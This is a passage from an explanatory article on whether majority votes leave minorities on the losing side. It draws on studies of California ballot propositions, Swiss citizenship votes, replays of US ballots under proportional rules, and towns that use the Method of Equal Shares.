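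The adjustment matters much more for the targeted propositions. Hajnal and colleagues also report each group's support for the six measures. All six passed, so the share of a group that supported a measure is also the share that won. The average share was 66% for white voters, 44% for black voters and 36% for Latinos. For Asian Americans, it was 47% on the four measures with enough respondents. So most votes cast by black and Asian American voters on these measures were also on the losing side, although the adjusted figures put both groups above 50%.

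The results on the contested measures were even more one-sided. Most Latinos disagreed with most white voters on five of the six measures and lost all five. Most black voters also disagreed with the white majority on five and lost all five, and most Asian Americans disagreed on three and lost all three.

Minorities did better on other propositions mainly because voters rarely divided along ethnic lines. On average, only 61% of white voters took the same side. Support for a proposition differed by 13 percentage points between white and black voters and by 10 between white and Latino voters, compared with 26 between liberals and conservatives. The column for cohesive groups doesn't show how minorities fared in disputes, because white voters may agree with a cohesive group. The study gives no success rate for contested propositions as a whole.

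The result also depends on who chose the questions. The exit polls mostly covered the more controversial propositions, and adding uncontroversial ones would have raised every group's success rate. A law that a minority wanted but couldn't get onto the ballot is never counted as a loss. Hajnal and colleagues mention the worry that wealthy interests control what reaches the ballot, but cite evidence that a variety of citizen groups also succeed.

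The result of a vote doesn't always decide how a minority is treated, either. The courts overturned the measure that denied services to illegal immigrants. The threat of a proposition may also push legislators to pass laws that harm or help a minority, and the count doesn't include those laws.

The surveys did not record sexual orientation, so Hajnal and colleagues couldn't include gay and lesbian voters. *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?* cites a 2007 study by Haider-Markel, Querze and Lindaman, who found that gay men and lesbians lost more often than they won when the public voted on their rights.

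### Swiss citizenship decisions

Counting wins can't show whether a minority would have done better if someone else had made the same decisions. *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2019) examines a rare case that allows this comparison. In Switzerland, immigrants apply for citizenship to the municipality where they live. In the early 1990s, about 79% of municipalities let local citizens vote on each applicant, by secret ballot or by a show of hands at an assembly.

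In 2003, the Swiss Federal Court ruled that secret ballots on citizenship applicants were unconstitutional, because rejected applicants have a right to appeal and secret voters give no reasons. Further rulings and new regional laws led about 600 municipalities to transfer the decisions to elected councils. Hainmueller and Hangartner compared each municipality's naturalization rate, the percentage of eligible foreigners who became citizens in a year, before and after the change. Their data cover about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009.

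When citizens voted, the average naturalization rate was 2.00% a year. Moving the decision to councils raised it by 1.22 percentage points, or about 60% (95% confidence interval 44% to 79%). The increase grew to more than 100% over the next three years. The researchers estimate that without the change, about 12,000 fewer immigrants would have become citizens over five years.

Several checks suggest that the change of decision-maker caused the increase. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so better-qualified people could not have rushed to apply when the rules changed. In the five years before the change, naturalization rates in these municipalities had followed the same trend as elsewhere. The rate also stayed the same for immigrants married to Swiss citizens, whose applications a federal office decides.

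Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia gained the most, while those from southern Europe gained little or nothing. This fits Hainmueller and Hangartner's earlier study of the secret ballots, *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (2013), which found that country of origin affected an applicant's success more than any other characteristic. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received about 40% more "no" votes than similar applicants from northern and western Europe.

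The councils probably weren't more sympathetic to immigrants than the voters who elected them. The main anti-immigration party's share of council seats closely followed its share of the local vote, and naturalization rates rose most where that party was strongest. Hainmueller and Hangartner think rates rose mainly because councillors had to justify rejections and a court could overturn them. When applicants won appeals, naturalization rates rose the following year in municipalities where councils decided, but not where citizens still voted.

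Voting rules that share out decisions could not have given these applicants a share, because they had no vote. The duty to give reasons protected them instead, because Swiss law defines which reasons are acceptable. Many political questions, such as how high a tax should be, have no such legal standard. The study therefore doesn't show that elected bodies always treat minorities better. Hainmueller and Hangartner quote the economist John Matsusaka's reminder that legislatures passed almost all of the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the American South.

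### Replaying US ballots under proportional rules

Another way to compare voting rules is to apply different rules to the same ballots. Chandak and colleagues did this with anonymous ballot records from the 2020 and 2022 general elections in 15 counties in California and Colorado. Each record shows one voter's choices in every race and on every yes-or-no question, so the researchers could treat the ballot as a series of decisions.

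They ran a separate replay for each group of voters who had received the same ballot. This produced 41 instances in Shasta County, California, with an average of 32 issues and 1,682 voters, and 169 instances in 14 Colorado counties. They left out instances with more than 10,000 voters because Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) took too long to compute.

The table shows the average results. Approval voting stands in for the actual rule, under which the option with the most votes wins:

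| Rule | Shasta: average satisfaction | 25th percentile | Gini | Colorado: average satisfaction | 25th percentile | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| PAV | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

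PAV reduced the Gini coefficient by about a quarter in Shasta County and a sixth in Colorado, while average satisfaction fell by only one or two percentage points. On a ballot with 32 issues, the voter at the 25th percentile in Shasta County would have won on about 11 issues instead of 8, while the average voter would have won on about half an issue fewer. Phragmén made the results even more equal but lowered average satisfaction more.

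These gains depend on how the researchers converted the ballots into approvals. In most races, people could vote for only one candidate, and the researchers assumed they approved of nobody else. A voter who would have been content with the runner-up therefore counts as a loser if the runner-up wins in the replay. When voters could choose several members of a board, the researchers treated the race as an election for a single seat and assumed that voters approved of every candidate they had marked.

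The replay also counts every issue equally, so winning a seat on a local board makes up for losing the race for governor. It settles statewide races separately for each group of voters with the same ballot, even though a state can have only one governor. PAV may also give an office to a candidate with fewer votes than a rival because that candidate's supporters lost elsewhere on the ballot. Many voters would find this hard to accept.

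The results don't show which groups gained. The ballots don't record voters' ethnicity or income, and the researchers didn't group voters by their choices. A lower Gini coefficient could mean that a persistent minority started winning, or that unlucky voters with little in common did slightly better. Chandak and colleagues say that political data of this kind need much more analysis.

### Towns that adopted the Method of Equal Shares

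Some towns have used a proportional rule, the Method of Equal Shares, for participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and vote on which ones the town should fund. The standard rule funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The Method of Equal Shares divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares.

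Wieliczka in Poland was the first to use the method, in April 2023. *Election Results*, a list of votes that used the method, also includes Aarau in Switzerland and Świecie in Poland, which adopted it later that year.

| | Wieliczka | Aarau | Świecie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 6,586 | 1,703 | 2,553 |
| Projects on the ballot | 64 | 33 | 22 |
| Winners under Equal Shares | 30 | 17 | 17 |
| Winners the standard rule would have chosen | 23 | 7 | – |

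Under Equal Shares, 18% of voters in Wieliczka got none of the projects they had voted for. The standard rule would have raised that to 28%, according to Flis, Faliszewski, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*. The average voter got 1.61 projects, compared with 1.47 under the standard rule. The standard rule would also have funded no projects in the southern part of the municipality, and some residents would have lived 6.1 km from the nearest one. The greatest distance under Equal Shares was 3.4 km.

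*Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Aarau, where each voter distributed ten points among at least three projects. Five districts, mainly on the edge of the city, won more projects than they would have under the standard rule, and no district won fewer.

Supporters of expensive projects lost out. A "wild bees' paradise" was the third most popular proposal in Aarau, with support from 34% of voters, but it would have used 40% of the budget. It lost because its supporters, about a third of the voters, controlled only about a third of the money. This trade looks better when measured in projects rather than money, because several small projects can replace one large one.

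Both analyses come from people with a stake in the method. The Wieliczka team included Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron, who invented it, and Pournaras and colleagues helped design the vote in Aarau. Their main comparisons apply the standard rule to the same ballots, which shows that some areas would have missed out under that rule. The comparisons don't follow neighbourhoods from one year to the next, so they don't show that those areas had been losing for years.

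Comparing the rules on the same ballots also assumes that people would have voted the same way under either one. In Aarau, the proposals might also have been different under the standard rule. The average proposed project there cost 14% of the budget, about half the usual share in 345 earlier votes held elsewhere under that rule. Pournaras and colleagues think the new method encouraged residents to suggest cheaper projects, though other differences between the towns could also explain this.

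Ballot design affects the results too. Half of Wieliczka's voters marked only one project, which made it hard to give them anything if that project lost. *Świecie 2023* explains that Świecie therefore required voters to mark at least three. This makes it more likely that at least one project a voter marked will win, but some voters may benefit little, because the winning project may be a third choice they hardly care about.

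Residents may also start to free-ride. In Wieliczka, an educational nature trail costing 100,000 złoty lost because its supporters had only 93,900 złoty left. Many of them had also voted for a more popular plan to renew the town's green areas, and 40,000 złoty of their money had gone to it. In the next vote, they would have a reason not to vote for a popular project, even if they supported it.
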